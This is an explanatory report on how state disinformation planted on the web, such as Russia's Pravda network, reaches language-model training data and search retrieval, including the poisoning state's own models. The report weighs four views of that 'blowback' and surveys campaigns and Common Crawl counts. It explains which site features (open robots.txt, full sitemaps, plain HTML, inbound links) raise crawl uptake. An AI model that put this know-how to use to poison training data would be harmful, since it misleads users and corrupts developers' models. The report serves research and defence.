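# Blowback from state disinformation onto the poisoning country's own AI systems

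## How planted text reaches a language model, and what blowback means

Developers train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, largely on text from the public web. Some states also publish propaganda there. Planted text is text that a state or its contractors put on the open web to influence foreign readers or foreign AI systems. It appears on covert sites or in state media, which are outlets that a government openly owns or controls. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, uses the term "LLM grooming" for publishing such text in bulk so that language models absorb or cite it.

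However, planted text can also reach the AI systems of the state that planted it, or of its allies. This is called blowback. For Russian propaganda, the home models are those built by Russian companies such as Yandex and Sber, and the allied models are those built in Belarus and China, which are aligned with Russia. All of these models can draw on the same web as models built elsewhere. Researchers have measured very little blowback directly, but they understand fairly well how it would happen.

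### From a web page to an answer

In January 2023 the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article that repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), showed that Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, could complete the article almost word for word when given its opening sentence. The article had made it through every stage between publication on the web and the model's training, which many planted pages fail to do.

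Some sites fail because of how their owners built them. A crawler is a program that visits web pages and saves them. A site's robots.txt file lists the parts that crawlers may visit, though a crawler can ignore it, and a sitemap lists the addresses of the site's pages to help crawlers find them quickly. A propagandist who wants crawlers to save a site's pages will allow access in robots.txt and list the pages in the sitemap, as the pro-Kremlin Pravda network does. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that Google described in 2024, used pages whose text appears only after a browser runs a script. The crawler that DFRLab studied does not run scripts, so it saved those pages without their text. Press releases on the same domains loaded as plain pages, and Llama could complete one of them, an announcement by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, nearly verbatim. Nothing suggests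 that anyone at Glassbridge planned either outcome.

That crawler belongs to Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit whose archive goes back to 2008. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after leaving Google, where he had come to worry that the company's data would give it a monopoly on innovation. Common Crawl aims to give anyone free access to the kind of web data that only large search companies had. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) gives the fullest account of the organisation. Of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023, at least 30 used some version of the archive, and it made up more than 80% of the training text of OpenAI's GPT-3.

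Common Crawl does not save the whole web. In August 2023 its database held about 25 billion addresses, and each monthly crawl took in three to five billion of them. (DFRLab puts recent crawls at roughly two billion.) The choice depends mainly on a score called harmonic centrality. For a given domain, one takes every other domain, counts the links on the shortest path from it to the given domain, and adds up the reciprocals:

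H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), summed over all domains y other than x.

A domain that links directly to a site adds 1 to the site's score, a domain two links away adds a half, and a domain with no path to it adds nothing. The score also determines how many pages the crawler takes from each site. A new propaganda site with no incoming links therefore has a poor chance of being crawled, but a network can improve that chance by persuading or paying others to link to the site. Roughly half of the addresses in each crawl were fetched in earlier crawls, which may help explain why DFRLab found the RT article in the archive at least 17 times in 2023.

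Common Crawl has no policy of removing pages from its archive for being propaganda. Its staff told Baack that they leave in hate speech, for example, because people who study it need it. They intervene by hand only against spam that traps the crawler. Publishers such as *The New York Times* block the crawler. If reliable outlets keep blocking it and propagandists keep allowing it, propaganda will presumably make up a larger share of the archive's material on contested subjects.

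AI developers are responsible for removing bad text from the archive before they use it. Most of the developers in Baack's sample relied on versions that others had already filtered, such as Alphabet's C4. The popular filters are crude. They remove pornography, menus and error messages, but a fluent false article about laboratories can get through. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, is a bigger obstacle for a propagandist who relies on volume, because it can reduce a thousand identical copies to one, though translations and paraphrases are harder to catch. Meta does its own filtering, deduplication and quality scoring. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages during 2023 from RRN, a site belonging to Russia's Doppelgänger operation, yet DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of that material. Meta's processing or the choice of crawls may have kept it out. The researchers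 think the RT article got through because the archive held so many captures of it, which is plausible but unproven, since outsiders cannot reconstruct Meta's training set.

The surviving text goes into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. Little stops a document at this point, although a single page among billions may leave no detectable trace. Training on the text slightly alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and deleting the original page doesn't reverse that change. DFRLab regards complete retraining as the only real fix.

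Post-training can still keep a planted claim out of a model's answers. In a common version, workers rank several responses to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model towards those they prefer. A claim that workers consistently rank low should appear less often, even if the pretrained model could recite its source. DFRLab tested a base model, which has not had this training, because a finished chatbot's answers would have hidden what the model learned in pretraining.

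Planted text can bypass all of these stages through retrieval. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and pass the results to the model, so an article published this morning can shape an answer without having been in a training set. This is also much easier to remedy, because the operator can block the domain. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 audit of four chatbots, connects most citations of Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. Finally, some services run an output filter, a separate check that blocks or replaces an answer after the model has produced it. The filter can suppress a planted claim but does not change the model's weights or the search index.

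### Why the text is hard to aim, and how it comes back

None of these steps depends on who collects the text. Common Crawl offers the same files to a laboratory in California and to one in Moscow, and the features that attract the target's crawler to a page (an open robots.txt, a full sitemap, plain HTML, plenty of inbound links) equally attract a friendly one. A site owner can use robots.txt to ask a particular crawler to stay away, but compliance is voluntary, and the request does not cover copies on other sites or in an archive that the friendly developer downloads later. Hidden marks or a secret list of planted sites might help a friendly developer identify the planted text, at some risk of exposing the operation.

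Planted text has four possible routes home: shared web archives, shared search results, weights inherited from another developer's model, and distillation.

The home developer may download the planted page itself in an archive such as Common Crawl, or its chatbot may retrieve the page through a search index. In principle, someone could recognise the page and discard it. Laundering makes this harder, because when other sites copy, translate or quote a planted article, the version that arrives may carry the address of an innocent local newspaper.

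The other two routes are less visible. In the first, a company builds on model weights that another developer has published, as developers often do, instead of paying for pretraining from scratch. The new model inherits whatever the original absorbed in training, including text planted to mislead the original developer's users. The second is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A planted claim gets through only if the first model states it, so good post-training of the first model gives the second some protection. A list of planted sites is of little use in either case, because the home developer never sees the pages. The archive route rests on a well-documented industry practice, but how much planted text moves along the other three routes has so far mostly been inferred.

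### The Cold War precedent

The word "blowback" comes from an older version of the same problem. For decades the CIA owned, subsidised or influenced dozens of publications abroad. *Worldwide Propaganda Network Built by the C.I.A.* (Crewdson, 1977), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that former officers had worried about "blow-back" and felt helpless to avoid it. They meant that American correspondents might pick up the agency's stories overseas, some of them false, and send them home as news.

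A U.S. Senate committee under Frank Church, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, called blowback "fallout" and documented a good deal of it. In 1967, after the press had exposed several CIA-sponsored organisations, senior official Desmond FitzGerald ordered the agency to stop publishing inside the United States. The same order described domestic fallout from foreign publications as "inevitable and consequently permissible". A former holder of FitzGerald's post explained the inevitability by testifying that British intelligence in the nineteenth century could plant an outrageous story in a local paper and feel fairly sure that nobody elsewhere would hear of it. By the 1970s, nothing prevented the Associated Press from carrying such a story to America.

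The clearest case is Chile. During the CIA's campaign around the 1970 election there, an agency cable of 25 September reported "continued replay" of its material in seven Latin American cities and added that items had also run in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. *The CIA and the media* (Bernstein, 1977) also reported that black propaganda sent by wire from Santiago often turned up in American publications. The Senate committee thought fallout was most serious where few other reporters had covered a subject and the public therefore depended on a "polluted" channel. This is close to what researchers now call a data void. The committee gave China in the 1960s as an example. Some of the CIA's books on China circulated mainly in the United States before they were distributed abroad, and E. Howard Hunt, who had handled the agency's contacts with publishers, hinted that this was partly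 deliberate. The committee collected individual cases like these but could not tell how much of the American public's information came from the agency.

The CIA tried to separate its foreign and domestic audiences. Forum World Features, a news service it owned in London, had 30 American newspapers among its clients. Refusing their business would have damaged the service's cover, so according to Crewdson the staff made a "somewhat frantic effort" to send them only legitimate stories. The agency also told senior people at the major American dailies that it controlled two European news services, in effect warning them not to trust those services. Both measures depended on knowing who the customers were, which the owner of a public website does not know.

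American law approached the problem through two sets of rules, one of which governs the government's open broadcasting and information work. The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorised information programmes for foreigners, and a 1972 amendment expressly banned distributing that material domestically. The Zorinsky Amendment of 1985 tightened the ban and prohibited using the money to influence American opinion (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Public Diplomacy*, 2012). By 2012 supporters of reform were arguing that the internet had made the distribution ban unenforceable, while opponents feared that lifting it would encourage officials to persuade their own citizens. Congress sided with the reformers, and since July 2013 broadcasters under USAGM, the agency that oversees Voice of America, have been able to supply their programmes on request inside the United States, according to the agency's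 page *Facts About Smith-Mundt Modernization*. The ban on using funds to influence domestic opinion remains, but USAGM (2019) concluded in guidelines for its staff that this ban does not stop them from using the internet.

Covert work falls under a different rule. In the early 1970s the CIA's director, William Colby, forbade any activity that carried even an indirect risk of influencing domestic opinion. Taken literally, this would have ended most foreign propaganda, given what his colleagues said about fallout. The statute that Congress passed in 1991, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, is narrower. It bars covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". It doesn't cover text that reaches Americans by accident, so in practice Congress had given up on keeping the material out and regulated only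 its purpose.

### Presence, effect and harm

Evidence that planted text has come back may show that the text is present in the data, that it changes a model's answers, or that it harms the state that planted it, and each of these needs its own measurement. The RRN pages were present in Common Crawl, but DFRLab could not detect them in Llama. That result is ambiguous, since a model can learn a claim from many articles without being able to reproduce any one of them. Conversely, a base model that completes a propaganda text from its first sentence, as with the RT article, might call the same claim false after post-training when a user asks about it.

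A planted story that returns home does not necessarily harm the government that planted it. A government that wants its own citizens to believe the story may count its return as a success. A CIA study in the House Intelligence Committee's *The CIA and the Media* (1978) describes how Soviet media covered the kidnapping of the Italian politician Aldo Moro. The French communist newspaper *L'Humanité* hinted that Western secret services were involved, "undoubtedly at Soviet suggestion" in the CIA's opinion, and Radio Moscow then quoted the newspaper as an independent source. The study calls such "feedback", which so troubled the US Congress, "normal practice for the Soviets". It is an adversary's account, however, and offers no proof that the Soviets prompted the newspaper.

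A state is less likely to want its own officials to believe its disinformation. The CIA took this danger seriously with black propaganda, which appears to come from an unfriendly source and hides its true origin so well that it can fool the government that wrote it. An agency regulation required the operations directorate to warn analysts whenever such an operation might sway senior US officials or distort intelligence estimates. The Senate committee found no similar arrangement for Congress or the public.

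## Four views on how much comes back

Hardly anyone has argued directly about blowback onto AI systems. The closest is Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, in the C4ISRNET opinion piece *Inside China, artificial intelligence is a snake eating its own tail* (2026). Buccino thinks Chinese censorship is corrupting the AI that China's own leaders rely on, because it keeps honest reporting out of the training data. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang makes a related point about surveillance and control, explaining that people under repression hide what they think, so the government's AI learns less from their data. Farrell, Newman and Wallace warn in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can feed autocrats' own ideologies back to them. All three works concern what a government does to information at home, whereas planted text begins as a message to foreigners.

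In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti urges the United States to secretly corrupt its adversaries' military AI. He considers retaliation and the blame that might follow if a corrupted system killed civilians, but not the possibility that the bad data could end up in American models. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes data flowing both ways between autocracies and democracies, which covers only part of the problem.

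The four views below are therefore assembled from work on related questions. The researchers named under each view accept some of its premises or provide evidence for them, but most have never considered its conclusion.

For one planted claim and one home model, let p₁ be the share of the model's answers on the subject that repeat the claim, and p₀ the share that would repeat it if nobody had planted anything. The effect of blowback is p₁ − p₀, and the four views disagree about its size. A high p₁ alone is weak evidence of blowback, because p₀ may be just as high.

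### The leakage view

1. Developers in the poisoning state and its allies use the same archives, reference sites and search results as developers in the targeted countries.
2. Laundering hides the origin of planted text, so developers cannot reliably remove it.
3. A modest amount of text can change what a model says.

Conclusion: planted text will change the answers of some home and allied models, and a state will find this hard to avoid.

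The evidence for shared sources is good. DFRLab found Pravda pages in Common Crawl, and Wikipedia is a second route into training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the Russian-language edition relied on the network more than any other. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) counts over 1,900 links in 44 editions, nearly half of them in Russian. A company building a Russian-language model would presumably want to train on that edition more than a company in California would.

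Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, argues that programmers cannot keep text from paid commenters and bots out of training data because it imitates real discussion too well. Ordinary citation also makes filtering harder. ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network* documents pages on other sites that link to the network, and a developer who blocks only the network's own domains still keeps those pages.

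Two experiments support the claim about quantity. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, used 6,400 documents to make a model more favourable to the Chinese government, and the change carried over into other languages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, shifted small models' preferences with tiny shares of planted text. This is still the premise most open to doubt, because Waight and colleagues gave an existing model extra training on state media, which is far more concentrated than planted pages scattered through a general archive.

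### The redundancy view

1. A home model learns largely from text written under the state's control.
2. Official pressure pushes the model towards the state's line, whatever it has learned.
3. Planted text mostly repeats that line.

Conclusion: p₀ is already high, so planted text adds almost nothing.

Yang gives a demographic reason for expecting this. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China and eight in ten Russian speakers live in Russia, so anyone training a model in either language must draw mostly on a government-managed web. Waight and colleagues found that matches to state-coordinated media were about 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia in the Chinese part of one large open corpus. In Russia, Ruwiki's makers have copied and rewritten Wikipedia. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Party line editing* (2024) cites a count by the independent outlet Bumaga of about 110 articles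 on the war missing from the copy.

Russian companies have a fair idea of what Vladimir Putin wants from their models, since he has objected to Western ones for reflecting Western ethics and norms (The Moscow Times, 2024). According to C4ISRNET, Chinese models asked about the detention of Uyghurs either refuse to answer or give answers that resemble a party press release. Planted text would hardly make such answers more loyal. ISD notes that the Pravda network mainly republishes pro-Russian Telegram channels and state media, so it also invents less than one might expect.

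However, some planted text contains claims that home media never publish. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of planning documents, one of which proposed a site for Armenian readers with false information about politicians. Russian newspapers may never have run those stories, so the planted pages could be a Russian model's main source for them. Black propaganda, written in an opponent's voice, is even harder to reconcile with the redundancy view. The view is also weaker for allied models. Chinese state media have their own priorities and need not repeat every Russian claim, so a Chinese model might have little besides the planted text to draw on when a user asks about an obscure one. The redundancy view is most convincing for Russian models on the war in Ukraine, where official text is plentiful.

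### The failure view

1. Chatbots rarely repeat planted claims, even when researchers ask about those very claims.
2. When they do, the usual cause is a data void, and ordinary users seldom ask about such topics.
3. Reports of greater success rest on small or opaque tests and on the propagandists' own boasts.
4. Text that fails to influence foreign models will also fail to influence home models.

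Conclusion: planting barely works on anyone, so little can come back.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* is the main statement of the first three premises. It reports that 5% of chatbot answers supported the planted claim, and adds that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, reached a similar result at a much larger scale, with 6,000 questions and five models. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Alena Radina of the University of Technology Sydney, writing for UTS (2025), calls the grooming story "not quite a legitimate source for panic". Radina also cites a boast by John Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, that his websites had infected about 35% of the world's artificial intelligence.

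Some tests are less reassuring. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did well but that some search engines' AI summaries deserved more caution. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models repeated contested or false claims in about seven in ten answers on contested topics. GDI chose topics with little mainstream coverage, so its result fits the data-void explanation. The result still shows that planting claims can work very well inside a void, and a propagandist can create a void by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has covered.

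The last premise has the least evidence behind it. These audits tested finished products from Western companies, which have good reasons to correct Kremlin claims. A Russian company has no such reason, so a claim that post-training suppresses in ChatGPT might survive in a Russian model trained on the same archive. However, an experiment by Graf and colleagues offers the view some support. Most of the planted preference disappeared from their larger models after general chat and safety training, though none of that training addressed the planted claims. If this holds for models of commercial size, the effect of planted text may fade whether or not the developer wants it to.

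### The separation view

1. Developers can identify known planted sites, remove them from training data and block them in search.
2. The state that planted the text knows its own sites better than any outsider does.
3. It can pass this knowledge to friendly developers without also helping its targets.

Conclusion: a state that wants to avoid blowback can do so at a tolerable cost and keep its text in front of foreign models.

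DFRLab and GDI supply the first premise, although both want to protect the targeted countries. DFRLab recommends auditing important archives so developers can remove harmful material before training. GDI proposes a regularly updated exclusion list of sites that investigators have traced to hostile states. A Russian developer could use the same methods with a better list.

Some evidence suggests that such a list could exist. According to RBC-Ukraine, one of the documents that Bloomberg described records about 200,000 web pages made for a project aimed at Germany, along with plans to update the content monthly and use it to train six AI platforms. A contractor who updates pages every month presumably knows their addresses. But nothing in that account suggests that anyone passes the addresses to Russian AI companies, and contractors with an incentive to inflate their results may not keep honest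 records.

Even an honest list would miss laundered copies. Graf and colleagues add that propagandists can post text in the comment sections of other people's websites, and that common filters don't separate a planted comment from the article above it because they evaluate whole documents. The third premise is the most speculative, given the risk of exposure.

### Which views can be true together

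The leakage and redundancy views are partly compatible. The leakage view could be right that a Russian model's training data contains a lot of planted text that nobody managed to remove, but wrong about the effect, because the model might give the same answers without that text.

Under both the redundancy and failure views, p₁ − p₀ should be close to zero. If planted text is redundant, the home model repeats the claim with or without it, whereas if planting fails, the model seldom repeats the claim in either case. The two views can't both be true of the same claim in the same model, but they can easily be true of different claims. For example, planted text could be redundant for a well-known Kremlin story about the war and fail for an obscure one about an Armenian politician.

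The separation view is compatible with a weaker version of the leakage view, in which planted text comes back unless somebody acts to stop it. It conflicts with the stronger version, because if copies can't be traced to their source, a list of sites will miss them. The failure view is compatible with separation but makes it pointless, because a state has no reason to filter out text that has no effect. Separation is worth doing only where planting works abroad and would also do some damage at home, which may be a fairly small set of cases.

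### The questions that divide them

1. How much planted text is in the data? Researchers can count pages in a public archive, but the more useful figure is the share of planted text in what a home developer keeps on a contested subject after filtering. A large share would favour leakage. A share that is tiny beside state media making the same claims would favour redundancy, and near absence would favour failure. Figures for a whole corpus can mislead. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of all the Chinese documents they examined to state-coordinated media, but as many as 24% of documents on some political subjects.

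2. How does the text travel? If most of it comes straight from planted sites, developers can block it, as the separation view requires. If it mostly arrives through encyclopaedias, local news, comments or another developer's model, leakage becomes more likely. A finding that it appears only when a chatbot searches for something obscure would support failure. Language matters too. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, found that AI assistants answering questions about Latvia's election cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian answers but only 4.0% of Latvian ones. Home models answer mostly in the more exposed language.

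3. How much is enough? The best test would train two copies of a large model that differ only in the planted text and then give both the same post-training. A lasting difference from a small dose would support leakage, and a difference that vanished would support failure. Repeating the test with plenty of state media in both copies would show whether the planted text still added anything, which the redundancy view denies. If only large doses work, even an imperfect filter may be good enough for separation.

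4. What do home models say, and why? A Russian model that repeats a Kremlin claim proves little, since it could have learned the claim from state media or received instructions to say it. Claims that appeared only on planted foreign sites are more informative. Repeating them would be strong evidence of leakage, especially if the model had no access to search. A model that repeats only what home media have also published fits redundancy. Silence on the planted claims is consistent with both failure and successful filtering, and only knowledge of the training data could tell those apart.

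5. Does agreement with the state count as harm? No experiment can settle this completely, because it depends on what the government wants. If it welcomes the claim at home, the leakage view describes something real but harmless. Evidence that officials had made worse decisions after relying on a home model would turn leakage into a serious problem and give the state a reason to attempt separation. Under redundancy, the damage would come from ordinary propaganda and censorship, and stopping the foreign campaigns would not repair it.

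6. Does separation work? A developer could remove every site on the planter's list, retrain the model and ask about the planted claims again. If the model stopped repeating them while foreign models continued, the separation view would be right. If the claims survived through copies, leakage would be. A model that kept repeating them because state media had taught it the same thing would bear out redundancy, and under the failure view there would have been little to remove in the first place.

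## Known campaigns and how much of their text is in web archives

Researchers have documented the Pravda network far better than any other campaign, and most of the debate about LLM grooming concerns it. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from Pravda and two other campaigns, Russia's Doppelgänger and China's Glassbridge. The planted pages it counted make up a tiny share of the archive, far smaller than the share from openly state-run news outlets.

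### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. VIGINUM's *PORTAL KOMBAT* (2024) describes 193 websites on shared infrastructure. The oldest 147 date from 2013 onwards and carry local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns, much of it about sport and festivals. Another 41 appeared in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and address Russian speakers in places such as Kherson and Mariupol. Only five, set up in 2023, were for Western readers, in English, French, German, Spanish and Polish. Their addresses contained the word "pravda", Russian for "truth", and most researchers now call the whole operation Pravda, though it has no connection with the newspaper of that name.

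Software fills the sites with posts copied from pro-Russian Telegram channels, stories from Russian news agencies and announcements from local authorities, translating them where necessary. Nobody seems to check the results. One French article, copied from the Russian agency TASS, translated the foreign minister Catherine Colonna's name as "The Column".

In a follow-up report, VIGINUM (2024) found that TigerWeb, a web development company in Russian-occupied Crimea, had a major role in creating and running the sites. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) traces the operation to TigerWeb's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, who was already building a Crimean news aggregator in 2011. He later worked as a project manager for a state-owned company that built the website of Crimea's Russian-backed government. The evidence that Moscow directs the network is thinner. According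 to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network*, VIGINUM noticed technical similarities to Inforos, a network that the United States believes Russian military intelligence, the GRU, administers. In July 2025 the Council of the EU (2025) sanctioned Shevchenko and TigerWeb for spreading pro-Russian content aimed at Western countries. None of this evidence shows a contract or a payment, so it is only a reasonable inference that TigerWeb works for the Russian state.

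The sanctions don't appear to have slowed the network. By early 2025 it had 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, with pages in Welsh, Basque and Māori. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) counts more than 150 websites and 80 languages. The network's five largest sources were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. The EU has banned several of these from broadcasting, so the network gives Russian media a way around the bans.

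In February 2026, for example, twenty of the network's sites claimed that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had told the Belgian prime minister in a phone call that the situation at the front was catastrophic. They cited Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab thinks it probably never happened. The story seems designed to weaken support for Ukraine inside the EU, but the sites and the Telegram channels that shared it published it in eleven languages, including Russian. Publishing in Russian is fairly typical of the network. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counted 150 sites, about 40 of which publish in Russian for cities and regions of Ukraine. A developer in Moscow could use their text without translating it.

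### How much it publishes

The most quoted figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, attributes it to the American Sunlight Project, but the project never counted the articles of 2024. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) is based on ten randomly chosen sites out of 97, each observed for 48 hours in January or early February 2025. They published 2,134 articles between them, and the project scaled this up:

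2,134 ÷ 10 = 213.4 articles per site in 48 hours

213.4 × 97 sites ≈ 20,700 articles in 48 hours, or about 3.8 million a year.

The project's own total of 20,273 is slightly lower and corresponds to 95 sites. The result is an uncertain estimate of the rate at the start of 2025. The Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles, and without it the same calculation gives about 2 million a year. But the sample happened to miss the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days, so the project considers its estimate too low.

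The network probably published fewer than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the website Pulse-Z, ISD put that year's average at about 6,000 articles a day, or 2.2 million for the year. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* counts just over 3.7 million articles in the network's whole history. A 2024 total of 3.6 million would leave hardly any for other years, yet VIGINUM found that the first five Western sites had published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023. The rate has risen since. ISD recorded up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, and a year at that pace would produce 8.4 million.

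The number of different texts is much smaller. For example, the American Sunlight Project found the same English articles on the front pages of the North Korean and Syrian sites. Fabrication is rarer still, at least among the claims checked so far. NewsGuard had identified 207 provably false claims across the network by early 2025. Most of the rest is presumably slanted or selective news, which is harder for a developer to recognise as propaganda and less likely to introduce claims that are missing from a model's other training data.

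### Whether crawlers are the audience

The American Sunlight Project considers three motives, which could all apply at once. The operators may want to get their text into language models, saturate the web generally, or persuade people of a claim by repeating it in several places. The project thinks automated readers are the most likely audience because the sites are so hard for people to use. They have no search function, pictures overlap the text, and scrolling sometimes fails. In December 2024 the site for the United States received 955 visits, averaging 29 seconds each. The median Telegram channel in the network had eight subscribers. The project also notes that the Western sites appeared within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

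Few people read these sites, but that would also be true if the campaign had wanted human readers and failed to get them. The operators did try social media. The project found 12 working X accounts linked from the sites and another 29 that X had suspended or otherwise disabled. The loss of those 29 accounts must explain some of the low readership.

The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the sites for Ukrainian cities used nearly the same template from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. TigerWeb's early local portals were already copying other people's news in bulk. DFRLab found that fourteen of TigerWeb's news sites shared a Google AdSense code with the company's own website. AdSense pays site owners for displaying advertisements, so the business may have started partly as an ordinary content farm, where volume and search rankings matter more than quality.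 The EU's 2022 bans on Russian broadcasters may also explain the move into Western languages.

The operators clearly wanted to be found through search engines. VIGINUM tested the French site on Google and found that it wasn't among the first results for general searches such as "France Ukraine", but came top for unusual ones tied to current events, such as "leader palestine syndicate". Ranking high for obscure queries is equally useful for reaching chatbots that search the web and people who do, as are the open robots.txt file and the full sitemap.

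Most of the sites in other languages acquired an English version, which is harder to explain if the sites were meant for human readers. Each new English version repeats articles that the network has already published elsewhere. This does little for a Korean reader, but it would be an easy way to fill a crawl with English text. However, someone may just have added a language menu to a shared template. If the operators were targeting training data, this is a poor method, because deduplication removes repeated text.

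NewsGuard considers it settled that the network is meant to influence AI systems, partly because chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers in NewsGuard's own audit. But the audit measures what chatbots do with the text and can't establish why anyone published it. NewsGuard also cites a speech by John Mark Dougan, who stated the aim very plainly. At a round table in Moscow on 27 January 2025, he told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

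However, Dougan is not known to run the Pravda network. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, links him to a different operation, CopyCop, which set up more than 300 fake news and political websites in 2025 with support from the GRU and a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. Recorded Future describes the Pravda network as a separate one that helps to spread CopyCop's stories. Dougan's speech is good evidence that a propagandist with GRU backing had thought of LLM grooming and was recommending it to officials, but it doesn't show what anyone asked TigerWeb to do. He also had reason to exaggerate in front of that audience, as he did when he boasted of infecting about 35% of the world's AI. The planning documents that Bloomberg described, which list six AI platforms to train, are stronger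 evidence of intent because they weren't written for an audience, but they concern other projects.

Dougan also complained at the round table that there were no good models for amplifying Russian news, because all of them had learned from Western media. He wanted to train models "from the Russian perspective". Someone with that aim would see planted text in a Russian model as an improvement rather than blowback. Meanwhile, according to Recorded Future, CopyCop probably writes its articles with uncensored versions of Llama 3, an American model.

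The Pravda network was probably built for search engines first, and language models became a welcome additional target later. DFRLab goes further and considers it almost certain that the operators intended to shape models' answers. This disagreement matters less for blowback than for judging the operators, because their intentions don't affect which crawlers can save the pages.

### Other campaigns and paid content

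Doppelgänger is best known for imitating the websites of real newspapers, including *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel*. It relied on social media to bring people to the fakes, and nothing suggests that its operators were interested in training data. It also ran a site under an original name, Reliable Russian News (RRN).

The firms behind Glassbridge republish Chinese state media under new names and distribute press releases for paying customers. They use pages that rely on scripts, which is some evidence that LLM grooming is not their motive, because anyone who wanted crawlers to save an article would avoid such pages.

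Israel has paid for work of this kind openly. In September 2025 Clock Tower X, an American firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, the US law that requires people doing publicity for foreign governments to disclose it. Its filing covers a $6 million contract for Israel, arranged through the advertising group Havas, which includes websites and other content meant to influence how GPT models frame their answers. The filing is more direct evidence of purpose than anything in the design of the Pravda sites, but it doesn't show that the work succeeded. A company in Crimea that doesn't register under the Act leaves no such record.

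### Planted pages in Common Crawl

For its April 2026 audit, DFRLab searched Common Crawl's index for pages from all three operations. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab thinks the crawler had begun to rank the domain higher. The operators were moving their scattered sites to a single domain at about the same time, in autumn 2024, which may explain why. Links that had pointed to dozens of addresses would then count towards one, which should raise its harmonic centrality and therefore the number of pages the crawler takes from it. The starting figure may also be misleadingly low, because the English site had previously used another address and a search for the new domain would miss anything Common Crawl had saved from the old one.

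Even 40,000 pages are only a fraction of what the site has published. DFRLab estimated the site's size from its sitemap and found that the site was growing much faster than the archived portion. This would be expected if the crawler limits how much it takes from each domain. Once a site reaches that limit, publishing twice as many articles adds few pages to the archive.

A recent crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so the share is

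40,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = 0.00002 = 0.002%,

or one page in 50,000. This overstates the site's share of a typical crawl, because the 40,000 pages accumulated over many months and the 2 billion belong to a single one. It also compares English pages with pages in every language. English accounts for a little under half of Common Crawl, so the share of English pages would be roughly double. The larger omission is the rest of the network. If each of 150 sites had 40,000 pages in the archive, they would come to 6 million, or 0.3% of one crawl. That is a very generous assumption, given that half the sites in the American Sunlight Project's sample published fewer than 30 articles in two days.

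Almost all of the archived Pravda pages are too recent to have been in the training data of the Llama model that DFRLab tested, so the audit could not establish whether a model had memorised them.

Doppelgänger's RRN site was archived more fully for its size, with nearly 10,000 pages saved. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) lists a research collection of about 14,000 articles from RRN and one other propaganda site. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since an archive also saves front pages and captures some articles more than once, but they suggest that a site can get much of its output archived without publishing millions of articles.

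DFRLab gives no total for Glassbridge. Many Glassbridge websites appear in the index, so a count of addresses alone would have suggested a large Chinese presence, but none of the archived article pages that the researchers checked contained any article text.

### Open state media

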